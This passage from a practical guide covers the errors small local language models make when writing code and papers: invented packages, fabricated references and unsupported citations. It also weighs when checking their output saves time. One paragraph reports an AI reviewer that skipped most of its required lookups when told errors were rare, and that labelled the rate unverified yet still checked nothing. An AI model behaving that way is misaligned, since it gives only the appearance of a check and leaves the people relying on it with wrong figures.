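Telling a model to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving it versions from an outside source substantially reduced the flaws. A small version update is rarely enough, because only 63 of the 1,289 flawed versions that the models chose had a flaw-free release with the same major version (the number before the first dot). Updates to a new major version are the most likely to change the functions themselves. The releases that models recall best are therefore often ones a project should avoid, and the model needs documentation in the prompt to use a safer release.

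### What each remedy catches

| Remedy | Invented package | Invented function | Wrong function | Anachronistic call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking the name up in the registry | Yes, unless somebody has registered it | No | No | No |
| Documentation in the prompt | No | Prevents many | Prevents many | Prevents many |
| Type checker | Yes, if the package isn't installed | Usually | No | Only if the function or its arguments have changed |
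| Lock file | No | No | No | Prevents new ones after an upgrade |
| Running the code | Yes | Yes, on lines that run | Only if the right answer is known | Only if the call fails |

Looking up a package name in the registry takes a second, and a script can check a whole file. Finding the name there proves little, because an attacker may have registered it, and npm replaces malicious packages with empty placeholders under the same name. The date of the first release is a better clue. If Muse Glimmer suggests a package first released in March 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff, it must have made up a name that somebody registered later.

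With **retrieval**, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Djire and colleagues added information on five packages from the registry. Across the eight small models, the share of invented names fell by an average of 11 percentage points in Python, 23 in Ruby and 25 in Rust. In JavaScript it rose by 13 points, and seven of the eight models got worse. Gemma 3 1B's share rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect that the npm search index or its settings caused the increase, so anyone building such a system has to test it separately for each language.

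Retrieval did little for code that had to match exact library versions, raising Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate in the test by Wu and colleagues only from 14.6% to 15.2%. It can also introduce errors. The doubled skewness call came from a set-up with retrieval, and the model probably copied it from the retrieved text.

**Documentation in the prompt** has the best evidence behind it, but the experiments overstate its benefit. Ashik and colleagues always supplied the documentation of the right function, whereas a user may not know which function to look up, and a search program may find the wrong one. Letting the model decide when to look something up is also risky. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 questions, each of which stated the library version, and it never used the tool. A model looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and it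 doesn't recognise an outdated call as a gap.

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and most programs for local models let the user set it to zero. Djire and colleagues found that doing so lowered the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 25.6% without making the suggestions less useful. The gain is small, and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B got worse.

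**Type checkers** read a program without running it and compare each call with the installed libraries. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 253 of Qwen3-30B's 1,000 answers that gave library versions in comments failed at installation. For another 57, the first error the checker reported was a function or property that the installed version didn't have. A type checker must check against the same library versions the finished program uses, and it can't catch a wrong function that accepts the same input as the right one.

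A **lock file** records the exact version of every package in a working installation, so that later installations match it. This protects the program from upgrades that change a function it uses. But if the first installation included a flawed or malicious package, later ones will include it too.

Crashes nearly disappeared in the data-engineering test, which suggests that running code in the environment where it will be used exposes most invented functions. The models in that test had no internet access, though. An agent that can install packages may try one name after another until an installation succeeds, and an attacker could have registered that name. It is safer to let the agent run code freely but install only packages from a list that a person has approved.

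### A checklist for code that uses libraries

1. **Limit the choice.** The prompt should list the packages that the project already has and tell the model to use only those and the language's standard library. A model can't invent a package if the code needs no new one.
2. **Check every new name before installing anything.** The project's own website or documentation should give the same package name. A first release later than the model's knowledge cutoff is a reason to stop.
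3. **Ignore the model's version numbers.** The installer can choose the newest release that works with the rest of the project. A scanner such as `pip-audit` then compares the installed versions with a database of known flaws.
4. **Install new packages in isolation.** A container or virtual machine without passwords or personal files limits the damage if a package turns out to be malicious. An ordinary Python virtual environment doesn't, because its code can still read the user's files.
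5. **Paste in the documentation of the installed version.** The command `python -m pydoc scipy.integrate.cubature` prints the documentation for that function as it exists on the machine, so the version is always right.
6. **Run a type checker** in the same environment.
7. **Run the code with hidden warnings turned into errors.** In Python, `python -W error::DeprecationWarning script.py` stops at the first call that the library has marked as outdated. Some libraries use a different category, `FutureWarning`, which needs a second `-W` option.
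8. **Test the result on an input with a known answer.** For a list of numbers whose kurtosis somebody has worked out separately, the doubled skewness call would give itself away at once.
9. **Write the lock file last,** when the code has passed all the other checks.

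## Writing papers and long reports

An invented reference, like an invented software package, is a name that fits the usual pattern, and a registry lookup can show whether either one exists. The invented package causes an error at installation, but a reader can finish the paper without noticing the invented reference.

A summary only has to match one document. A prompt such as "write a paper on remote work and productivity" leaves out four things that the paper needs:

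| A paper needs | What a small model writes instead | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from outside the prompt | Common statements about the topic, then guesses at the details | A sound opening, with errors in the names, dates and figures |
| References | Real authors and journals attached to titles nobody published | A normal reference list |
| One argument over thousands of words | Sections that repeat or contradict one another | 240 participants in the methods and 214 in the results |
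| Results that somebody obtained | Numbers of a plausible size | A neat table with no data behind it |

A larger model doesn't help with the last row, because a model given only the prompt must make up any new measurement in its draft. Real results have to come from the author or from a script. A model of 4B or more can often write and run that script if it can open the data, as the data-engineering test showed. The author can then paste the output into the prompt for the draft.

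### Fabricated references

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on 69 passages from medical papers, each with one reference removed. The models had to supply the missing reference without searching the web. Of their 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four databases.

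The smallest models were the worst at giving references. Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of those it gave. Qwen3 8B named a real paper with a working identifier in 0.9% of its answers, compared with 12.9% for the 235B version. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 77.6% but got every detail right in only 54.6%. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 passages had originally carried a fabricated reference, so the models had no real reference to recall for those passages.

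How often a model cites papers that don't exist depends on the request as well as the model. In the reference test described earlier, an 8B Llama model could name any papers on a topic, and the checker couldn't confirm that 42% of them existed. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) asked Llama 3.1 8B specific research questions, and 92.1% of the papers the model cited in computer science and 97.6% in biomedicine didn't exist. Fewer famous papers fit a narrow question, which probably explains much of the difference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked for references on set topics in four fields and couldn't confirm 48.3% of those from Mistral Small 3 (24B), compared with 11.4% of those from GPT-5 mini.

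Models fabricate more references when asked for recent work. All ten of Naser's models did so, by an average of 19 points compared with prompts that asked for foundational references. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a prompt that limited the publication years cut the share of GPT-4o's references that provably existed from 23.5% to 1.9%. The share for both open-weight models fell to almost zero. The models still wrote well-formatted entries with years in the requested range.

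Even references to real papers often contain errors. Among references with a working identifier, Topaz and colleagues found that 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% had the right year, but only 51.7% had the right list of authors. Most of the faulty lists gave the correct first author followed by invented co-authors, so a specialist who recognises the first author and the journal will probably not notice the error.

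The simplest precaution is not to ask for references. The models in Naser's study wrote no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't request any. A prompt can instead tell the model to write "[source?]" after each claim that needs a source, and the author can then look for them.

### Writing from real sources

A model is less likely to invent papers if a search program supplies real ones, but a paper may still not support the sentence that cites it.

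In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had Qwen3 4B write 63 briefs with citations on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. Each brief had to answer a question taken from a real paper, using sources that a search program picked from 1,062 documents. A small classifier judged whether each source supported the claim that cited it.

| Text shown from each source | Cited claims that the source supported | Sentences with no citation |
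|---|---|---|
| 400 characters | 45% | 51% |
| 800 characters | 55% | 53% |
| 1,200 characters | 57% | 58% |
| 1,500 characters | 58% | 54% |

At the best setting, a brief of about 1,250 words made 21 cited claims, and about 9 of them had no support in the source. Better search wouldn't have fixed this, because the share of supported claims was 58% both with search and when the model received the papers that the human authors had cited. Search did limit which papers appeared, because it found only 43% of the papers that the human authors had cited. The model used more than nine in ten of those.

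Showing the model more of each source helped more than repairing the brief afterwards, and had little downside. In a separate test with shorter briefs, deleting unsupported claims raised the share of claims that were supported from 44% to 69%, but lowered the share of the right papers that were cited from 39% to 27%.

Small models can do better with extra training. Asai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further to answer research questions from retrieved passages, and connected it to a search index of 45 million papers. None of the papers it cited were invented. When experts compared its answers with those written by other experts, they preferred the model's 51% of the time and the human ones 37% of the time, with the rest tied. The model's answers were twice as long, which may have helped, and the experts rated them as less well organised.

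The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B did better with ten passages than with five, but got worse as more were added. The trained version could handle up to 20.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8B model to plan its own searches and write long answers with citations. It averaged 65.6 across four tests, compared with 31.9 for Qwen3 8B without this training but with the same search tools, and 64.9 for OpenAI's Deep Research, a hosted product. The final training run took 27,000 hours of graphics-card time, but anyone can download the trained model.

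An 8B model can therefore write a good cited answer if it has suitable training and a good search service. Its searches go to outside companies, though, which defeats the purpose of choosing a local model for privacy. The model is also answering single questions, not writing papers. According to Nature Asia (2026), the OpenScholar researchers say such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

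### Accuracy and coherence over thousands of words

Longer texts contain more errors, and the error rate can rise as well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o to write biographies. In the 100-word biographies, 94.5% of the facts were right, compared with 90.5% in the 500-word ones. Planting an error in the first sentence of some biographies did not make the later sentences less accurate. Accuracy fell mainly because the model used its most reliable facts first and then had to add less certain ones.

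The tests covered only GPT-4o, so the percentages don't apply to small models. The same cause probably affects small models too, and they should run out of reliable facts sooner because they have fewer.

In direct comparisons, larger models were mostly more accurate than smaller ones in long answers. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), models of 1.7B to 3B wrote significantly more false text than models of 7B to 9B, although in the Gemma family the larger model did worse. *MAD-Fact* (2025) found that 76.3% of the facts in long answers from QwQ-32B were right, compared with 81.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), almost all models answered the same questions more accurately one at a time than together in one long answer.

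Models also follow instructions less well as the required text gets longer. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on seven kinds of task with checkable results, such as writing a news article that includes a given list of facts. As the required length rose from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words), the score out of 100 fell from 46.9 to 27.2 for Qwen3 8B and from 59.7 to 33.8 for Qwen3 32B. The larger model scored higher at every length, but both lost a little over 40% of their score. The best of the 23 models tested, the very large DeepSeek-R1, averaged only 54.6.

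Some results are more encouraging. In *LIFEBench* (2025), the quality of most models' writing peaked at around 500 to 1,000 words and then declined only slightly. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found about 0.53 contradictions per 10,000 words in very long stories by Qwen3 32B, close to the rate for commercial models. A paper probably gives a model more chances to contradict itself than a story does, since the same figures recur in the abstract, methods and results.

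A model writing a long draft can also get stuck repeating a passage. Restarting the section with a shorter target length is safer than raising the temperature. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cut the average writing score from 6.85 to 1.26 out of 10 when the models could choose from all possible tokens.

### What larger systems achieve

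Large models also struggle to cite accurately. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports, then checked every cited page. Eleven were hosted commercial models, and the three open-weight ones had far more than 40 billion parameters, so the results don't show how accurately small models cite.

| Model | Wrote a report with valid citations | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
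|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

The hosted models nearly always linked to a real page on the right subject, but the page often didn't support the claim. More searching made this worse. When GPT-5.4 could make 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%.

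The 4B model's 58% isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 48%, because the 4B model worked from a fixed set of research papers, GPT-5.4 searched the open web, and the judges were different. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where measures with similar names cover different things.

Some systems now carry out a whole study. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes one that finds earlier studies, decides which qualify and pools their results in a meta-analysis. It missed two studies that a human team had included in a published meta-analysis, one because its search didn't find it and the other because it couldn't download the full text. It also added studies that the human team didn't have, including one that the team's lead author judged irrelevant. A human team could make these mistakes too.

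The results in such a paper come from a repeatable calculation, which a small model can't provide when asked for a paper in one prompt. But according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), even the best systems handle individual papers better than the relations between them, and they still struggle to cite sources faithfully.

### Checking a reference

Checking that a paper exists is cheap because it means comparing a few short pieces of text with a database. Checking that it supports a claim is expensive because somebody has to find and understand the relevant passage. A full check has four steps:

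1. **Resolve the identifier.** Most papers have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. If the code leads nowhere, or to a different paper, the reference is wrong in at least one detail. Topaz and colleagues found the exact title of a real study on heart disease next to an identifier for an orthodontics paper.
2. **Compare the title and authors.** The comparison should include every author, because the invented names usually come after the first. If the paper is real, it is quicker to copy the whole entry from the database than to correct the model's version.
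3. **Find the passage.** Searching the paper for a number or a distinctive term from the claim is usually the fastest way. An abstract alone often isn't enough.
4. **Ask whether the passage says what the draft claims.** *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives an example in which a report cited a press release from the accounting firm PwC for two facts. The press release confirmed a $1 billion investment but didn't contain the percentage in the same sentence.

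A script can do the first two steps. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely each cited title matched the nearest title in several databases. The similarity was 0.9 or less for 0.4% of references in published papers and 50.3% of references written by language models.

A failed match doesn't prove that a reference is fake. The same researchers ran their program on 2.2 million references from published papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people reviewed these for about a month and confirmed that 739 (29%) were invalid. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers led nowhere. Reading references from PDFs can break identifiers, which then look invented.

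The third and fourth steps take far longer. Finding and reading 40 references at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours. A small model can help by comparing a claim with a passage, which is the kind of checking it does best, but a person still has to decide the doubtful cases. When Chaganti had two automatic judges assess the same 9,226 claims, they disagreed on a quarter of them.

Authors can't rely on reviewers to check their references. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

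### Editing, shortening and writing from notes

Most of the work on a paper isn't writing it from nothing. Small models can help with several of the other jobs because the author supplies the content:

- **Shortening** a paragraph is an ordinary reductive task, and the main risk is a lost qualification.
- **Editing** keeps the length about the same and changes only the wording. A program that marks the differences between two texts shows every change, so the author can catch a "may reduce" that has become "reduces".
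- **Formatting** a reference list adds nothing if every field is present. If a field is missing, the model may fill it in from memory, so a reference manager is safer.
- **Turning notes or a table into prose** makes the text longer but should add no new facts.

The last one is like the letter written from a database record, because the model supplies only the wording. The LongWeave results support treating such tasks separately from generative ones. One of LongWeave's seven tasks was to write a biography from a list of facts, scored by how many of the facts the text included. Qwen3 8B scored 76.9 and Qwen3 32B scored 79.8, although the 32B model was far ahead on the full set of tasks. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 69.9 on biographies but only 18.3 on news articles, which also had to follow a news agency's style rules.

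Turning notes into prose becomes generative when the model adds a claim, and a single word can do that. Suppose the notes for a results section are:

> 42 pupils, one school, six weeks. Mean reading score 61 before, 68 after. No control group.

A model might write, "The programme significantly improved reading, raising the mean score of 42 pupils from 61 to 68 in six weeks." The numbers are all correct, so a script that compares them will find no errors. But "significantly" implies a statistical test that nobody ran, and "improved" credits the programme with a gain that the pupils might have made anyway. The sentence also doesn't mention that the study had no control group. A reviewer can find these errors by tracing each word that makes a claim to the note it came from.

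The evidence on length suggests building a whole paper one section at a time. The author decides what each section should argue and gives the model the notes for that section, with a target of 500 to 1,000 words. Each prompt also lists the terms and figures that must stay the same throughout the paper, such as the number of participants. In *Lost in Stories*, most models contradicted themselves less when they continued or expanded an existing text than when they started from nothing. Once the draft is written, a script can list every number in it that doesn't appear in the notes.

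## Checking the output and deciding who should do the work

Checking forty references can take most of a working day, which may be longer than the model saved by drafting the paper. On any task, a small model saves time only if prompting it, checking its output and fixing the errors takes less time than the person would have needed alone.

### The decision rule

Handing a task to a model saves effort if

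T_ask + T_check + (1 − p) × [d × T_fix + (1 − d) × L] < T_own

The times and the loss are in minutes, and p and d are shares between 0 and 1:

- **T_ask** is the time to gather the input and write the prompt, plus any waiting during which the person can't do something else. For a batch, it is the set-up time divided by the number of items.
- **T_check** is the time to check one output.
- **p** is the share of outputs that are good enough to use unchanged.
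- **d** is the share of bad outputs that the check reveals.
- **T_fix** is the time to repair a bad output. If starting again is quicker, T_fix equals T_own.
- **L** is the loss from a bad output that nobody notices, such as the time somebody later spends finding and undoing the damage.
- **T_own** is the time the person needs without the model.

The left side is an average over many similar tasks. The person asks for and checks every output, repairs the share d of the bad ones, and bears the loss L from the rest.

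Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version of this calculation in *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of 220 professional tasks. The tasks took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. They assumed that reviewers notice every bad output and then do the whole task themselves, so d is 1 and T_fix equals T_own. The model's own running time is small, so using it saves time only if p × 404 is more than about 109, which means p must be above 27%. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to a human's in 12.5% of cases, and using it would have slowed them to 0.87 times their speed working alone. GPT-5, at 39%, would have made them 1.12 times as fast, although the model itself finished the tasks 90 times faster than they did. Both estimates understate how much the models help, because experts judged many of GPT-5's losing attempts usable.

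The rule above leaves out the mistakes people make without a model. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares the errors that remain in finished work done with and without AI. With this comparison, the break-even loss per error is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and leaves three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using as long as each extra error loses less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes.

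Lijo applied this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task that the researchers had chosen because the model did it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and got 60.0% of their answers right, while those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and got 84.5% right. The break-even loss was about 47 minutes, so GPT-4 saved time overall only if somebody could find and undo a wrong answer in less than that.

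### Three worked cases

The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a model of about 24B to 30B parameters. The invoice row gives minutes per value, for 5,000 values from 1,000 invoices.

| Task | T_ask | T_check | p | d | T_fix | L | Total with the model | T_own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a 20-page report | 3 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 5 | 60 | 18 | 60 |
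| One value from an invoice | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| One function in an existing project | 8 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 20 | 120 | 34 | 30 |

For the **summary**, the time saved depends mainly on how the output is checked. Comparing each sentence with the passage copied beside it takes 12 minutes, and the model then saves about 42 minutes. If the reader must also be sure that nothing important is missing, they have to read the report, which takes 45 minutes. That raises the total to about 51 minutes and removes most of the saving. The loss from an unnoticed error hardly matters here, because it would have to exceed 16 hours to cancel the saving.

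For the **invoices**, whether to use the model depends on how much time each unnoticed error wastes. Setting up the schema and scripts takes four hours, or 0.05 minutes per value. As in the earlier extraction example, the quote check flags 750 values, which take half a minute each to look at, and exposes a third of the 150 errors. The other 100 errors stay in the table. If each wastes 10 minutes, they add 1,000 minutes, and the whole job takes 27 hours instead of 50 by hand. The saving disappears if each error wastes more than about 24 minutes, which is unlikely if the table is only used to estimate yearly spending and quite likely if it triggers payments. If a person copying by hand would get 1% of the values wrong, that threshold rises to about 47 minutes.

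For the **function**, whether the model saves time depends on its success rate, p. At p = 0.6 the programmer loses 4 minutes on average, and the model only helps when p is above 0.7. Good tests can make up for a weaker model. If the project already has tests that cut the check to 3 minutes and reveal 95% of the faults, the total falls to 21 minutes with the same model.

Giving a short task to a model can take longer than doing it yourself, even if the model makes no mistakes. If writing three lines of code takes five minutes, and describing them and reading the result takes three minutes each, using the model takes six minutes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a trial in which doctors received GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients. Across 10,679 replies, the doctors spent more time reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer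 answers.

Even if a model's work is always right, someone still has to spend time asking for it and checking it, so the speed-up can't exceed T_own ÷ (T_ask + T_check). For the summary, that limit is four times. Lijo calculates a limit of 3.6 times for GPT-5 in the OpenAI study.

### How long to check

The person chooses when to stop checking. Lijo treats checking as a search in which, if an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each minute finds less than the one before, and it makes sense to stop when another minute of checking is expected to save only one minute. Solving for that point gives

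V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (L − T_fix)

and q is the share of bad outputs, 1 − p. If q is below the threshold q†, checking costs more than it saves.

Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to undo if it is missed. Checking is then worthwhile when the share of bad outputs is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%. If 15% of a model's outputs are bad, each output is worth about 14 minutes of checking. If 1.5% are bad, each is worth about 3 minutes.

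In both cases, 0.85% of the outputs still contain an error after checking. By this calculation, a better language model saves time for someone who checks sensibly but doesn't leave fewer errors, until it is good enough to use without checking. Making errors quicker to find reduces both the time spent and the errors left. If copied passages or numbered lines halve κ, the 15% model needs about 9 minutes of checking instead of 14, and half as many errors remain.

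The exact formula assumes a particular search curve and at most one serious error per output, but trusting the model too much is a mistake under any curve. In the example, someone who believes that a 15% error rate is 1.5% spends about 11 minutes less on checking, lets through ten times as many errors, and loses 33.5 minutes per task overall. Someone who is ten times too suspicious loses only 7 minutes.

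Lijo also tested over-trust in an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs containing nine financial figures each, and could look up every figure in the company's filing. 30% of the briefs had an error planted in one figure. The prompt counted a lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. When the prompt stated the true error rate, the reviewer missed no errors in 40 reviews. When the prompt gave the error rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

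Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was one model following prices in its prompt, so this isn't evidence about people, but it suggests leaving any praise of the drafting model out of a reviewer's prompt.

### Testing a model on one's own material

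Benchmarks can suggest which models to try, but p depends on the user's own documents and standards. A test of 100 items usually takes an afternoon, most of it spent writing the right answers:

1. **Draw the sample at random** from the real pile. A few items known to be difficult are worth adding, but with a separate score.
2. **Write the answers before seeing the model's.** Someone who has read a plausible wrong answer is more likely to accept it.
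3. **Keep half the sample back.** One half is for adjusting the prompt and choosing a model, and the other is for scoring the final choice once.
4. **Count the errors by kind.** For extraction, the kinds might be invented, miscopied, missed, and entered in the wrong field.

Reusing the first half for the final score makes the model look better than it is. In one of Lijo's simulations, the model succeeded 80% of the time on every type of task, and each type had ten trials. About 38% of the types reached nine or more successes by luck, with an average score of 93%. On fresh trials, the same types averaged 80%. When ten prompts are compared, part of the best one's lead also comes from luck.

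The kind of error matters because it determines d. Suppose two models both get 95% of the fields right. If one leaves the remaining 5% empty, a script can list the gaps and a person can fill them. If the other enters plausible wrong values, somebody has to check the whole table to find them.

#### How much a clean sample proves

If the true error rate is q, the chance that n items are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

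q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Items, all correct | The true error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Someone would need 352 outputs in a row without an error to justify skipping the check in the example above, where the threshold was 0.85%.

When the sample does contain errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With an observed error rate r in n items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is

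[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If 100 items contain five errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. In the invoice example, where an unnoticed error wastes 10 minutes, the model would still save time at 2% or 5% but would lose time at 11%, so it would be worth labelling another hundred items. Fifty invoices with five fields each give less information about the error rate than 250 independent items would, because errors cluster within documents.

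How long the work takes also needs to be measured, because people can misjudge it. Lijo reanalysed a study by METR, an independent evaluator, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real issues in early 2025. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools and misjudged the effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

#### When to repeat the test

A test result applies only to the exact set-up tested. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) describes three months of running open-weight models as coding agents on rented graphics cards and laptops. Jain concluded that success depended on the combination of model version, quantisation, runtime program, prompt template, context setting and agent program. A recipe that worked for one combination often failed for another. For example, Gemma 4 26B A4B sometimes wrote tool requests with a stray prefix, so the software did not recognise them.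 After one llama.cpp upgrade, Jain suspected problems with tool requests and reuse of the stored context, and went back to the old version the next day.

Changing the prompt can matter as much, as GPT-4o's unstable verdicts on correct programs showed.

Once the sample and its answers are saved in a folder, a script can repeat the test in minutes. The best way to compare an old and a new set-up is to run both on the same items and look only at those where the results differ. If a smaller quantisation gets four items wrong that the old version got right, and corrects three others, the test has found no real difference. If it gets twelve wrong and corrects one, the old version is the better choice.

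### How well people notice wrong answers

The rule is sensitive to d, which people seem to overestimate. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people scored about 46% without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

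Other studies found the same tendency at different strengths:

| Study | What people did when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) | 61.0% adopted its suggestion (77.0% did when it was right) |
| *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors | 66.0% of their answers were wrong too |
| *AI Knows Best?*, paid online participants | 75.5% of their answers were wrong too |

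Expertise helped the tutors by only about ten points. Some of these people would have been wrong without the AI, so the figures overstate its influence. In *AI Knows Best?*, though, a group that saw no suggestions made significantly fewer of these mistakes. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people were generally less accurate when judging AI drafts with planted errors than when judging clean ones.

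*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to mostly wrong AI advice almost eliminated that answer. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people relied on the AI less and overruled it more often.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one respondent had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who accepted code because it looked right reported such bugs more often, though a survey can't show whether one caused the other.

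If people accept 60% to 80% of wrong answers, d is 0.2 to 0.4. For the function in the worked example, lowering d from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the total time from 34 minutes to 54. This estimate of d is probably too low for work that can be checked against a source, since most of these experiments asked people to judge an answer by reasoning alone. It is reasonable for anyone who plans to "look over" an output without a source.

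Several habits can raise d:

- **Answer part of the question first.** In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, people who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answer didn't show the same bias. For a summary, a reader might note the three figures they need before opening it.
- **Compare instead of judging.** A quote check, the checklist for code that uses libraries and a database search for cited papers all turn an opinion into a comparison.
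- **Plant known errors.** If a colleague hides 20 wrong values in a batch of 400 and the checker finds 12, d is about 0.6. The planted errors should resemble real ones. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from another company, which left a duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

### When a large model hands coding to a small one

A hosted model can also take the person's place in the rule. It writes the request and checks the code that a free local model produces, which ought to reduce the number of expensive tokens. Jain tested this in October 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's hosted models, directing two quantised open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active.

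Each task was a small change to a TypeScript project. Opus read the project and sent the worker a specification. If it accepted the worker's code, it added the code to the project, and hidden tests then decided whether the task had succeeded. For comparison, Opus also did the tasks directly. The costs below count only Opus's tokens at list prices:

| Study | Who wrote the code | Passed | Cost per success |
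|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 3 runs each | Opus directly | 15 of 15 | $0.136 |
| | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, one request | 12 of 15 | $0.214 |
| | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, work split if Opus saw fit | 14 of 15 | $0.199 |
| 15 tasks, 3 runs each | Opus directly | 45 of 45 | $0.153 |
| | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 12 of 45 | $1.313 |
| | Qwen3-Coder 30B-A3B, tested later | 0 of 45 | no successes |

In the five-task study, all 26 successful delegated runs kept the local model's code, so it did useful work. Delegation still cost more, by 16% to 35% even in three task types where every run passed with or without it. Writing the specification and reviewing the answer used more of Opus's tokens than writing the code. In the rule's terms, T_ask + T_check was already larger than T_own, so even a worker that never failed wouldn't have helped. In a separate single-task trial, delegation took 126 seconds and direct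 work took 27 seconds.

The 15-task study had much stricter rules. The worker got one attempt, 120 seconds and 4,096 tokens, and had to return a single JSON object without changing the listed functions' parameters. It ran on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Nemotron's 12 successes came from only five of the 15 tasks, and in one of them Opus had rewritten the code. Each success cost 8.6 times as much as with direct work.

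The failures happened at different stages:

| Outcome | Nemotron | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's code passed the hidden tests | 11 | 0 |
| Passed after Opus rewrote the code | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected automatically for changed parameters | 13 | 26 |
| Rejected automatically for invalid JSON | 4 | 13 |
| Rejected by Opus after reading | 8 | 5 |
| Ran out of time, cancelled or not reviewed | 8 | 1 |

The largest group of failures came from renamed parameters. Programmers often put an underscore before a parameter that a function doesn't use yet, as in `_entries`. When the workers filled in the function, they often renamed it `entries`, and the automatic check rejected the code even though the change makes no difference to ordinary callers. After the study, Jain ran the hidden tests on the 36 pieces of code that had failed only for this reason, without changing them. Nineteen passed, 12 from Qwen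 and 7 from Nemotron. The other 17 contained real faults, such as wrong totals and missed edge cases. The 19 that passed don't count as successes, because Opus never reviewed them, but Qwen's 0 of 45 clearly understates how often it wrote working code.

Jain reports a flaw in the direct comparison. A subscription limit stopped 16 sessions in the Nemotron study, eight in each group, before any model had started. The written plan was to keep every scheduled session, but Jain replaced these with new runs. The gap is still large if the stopped sessions count as failures, with direct work passing 37 of 45 and delegated work 8 of 45.

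Other limits affect how far the results apply:

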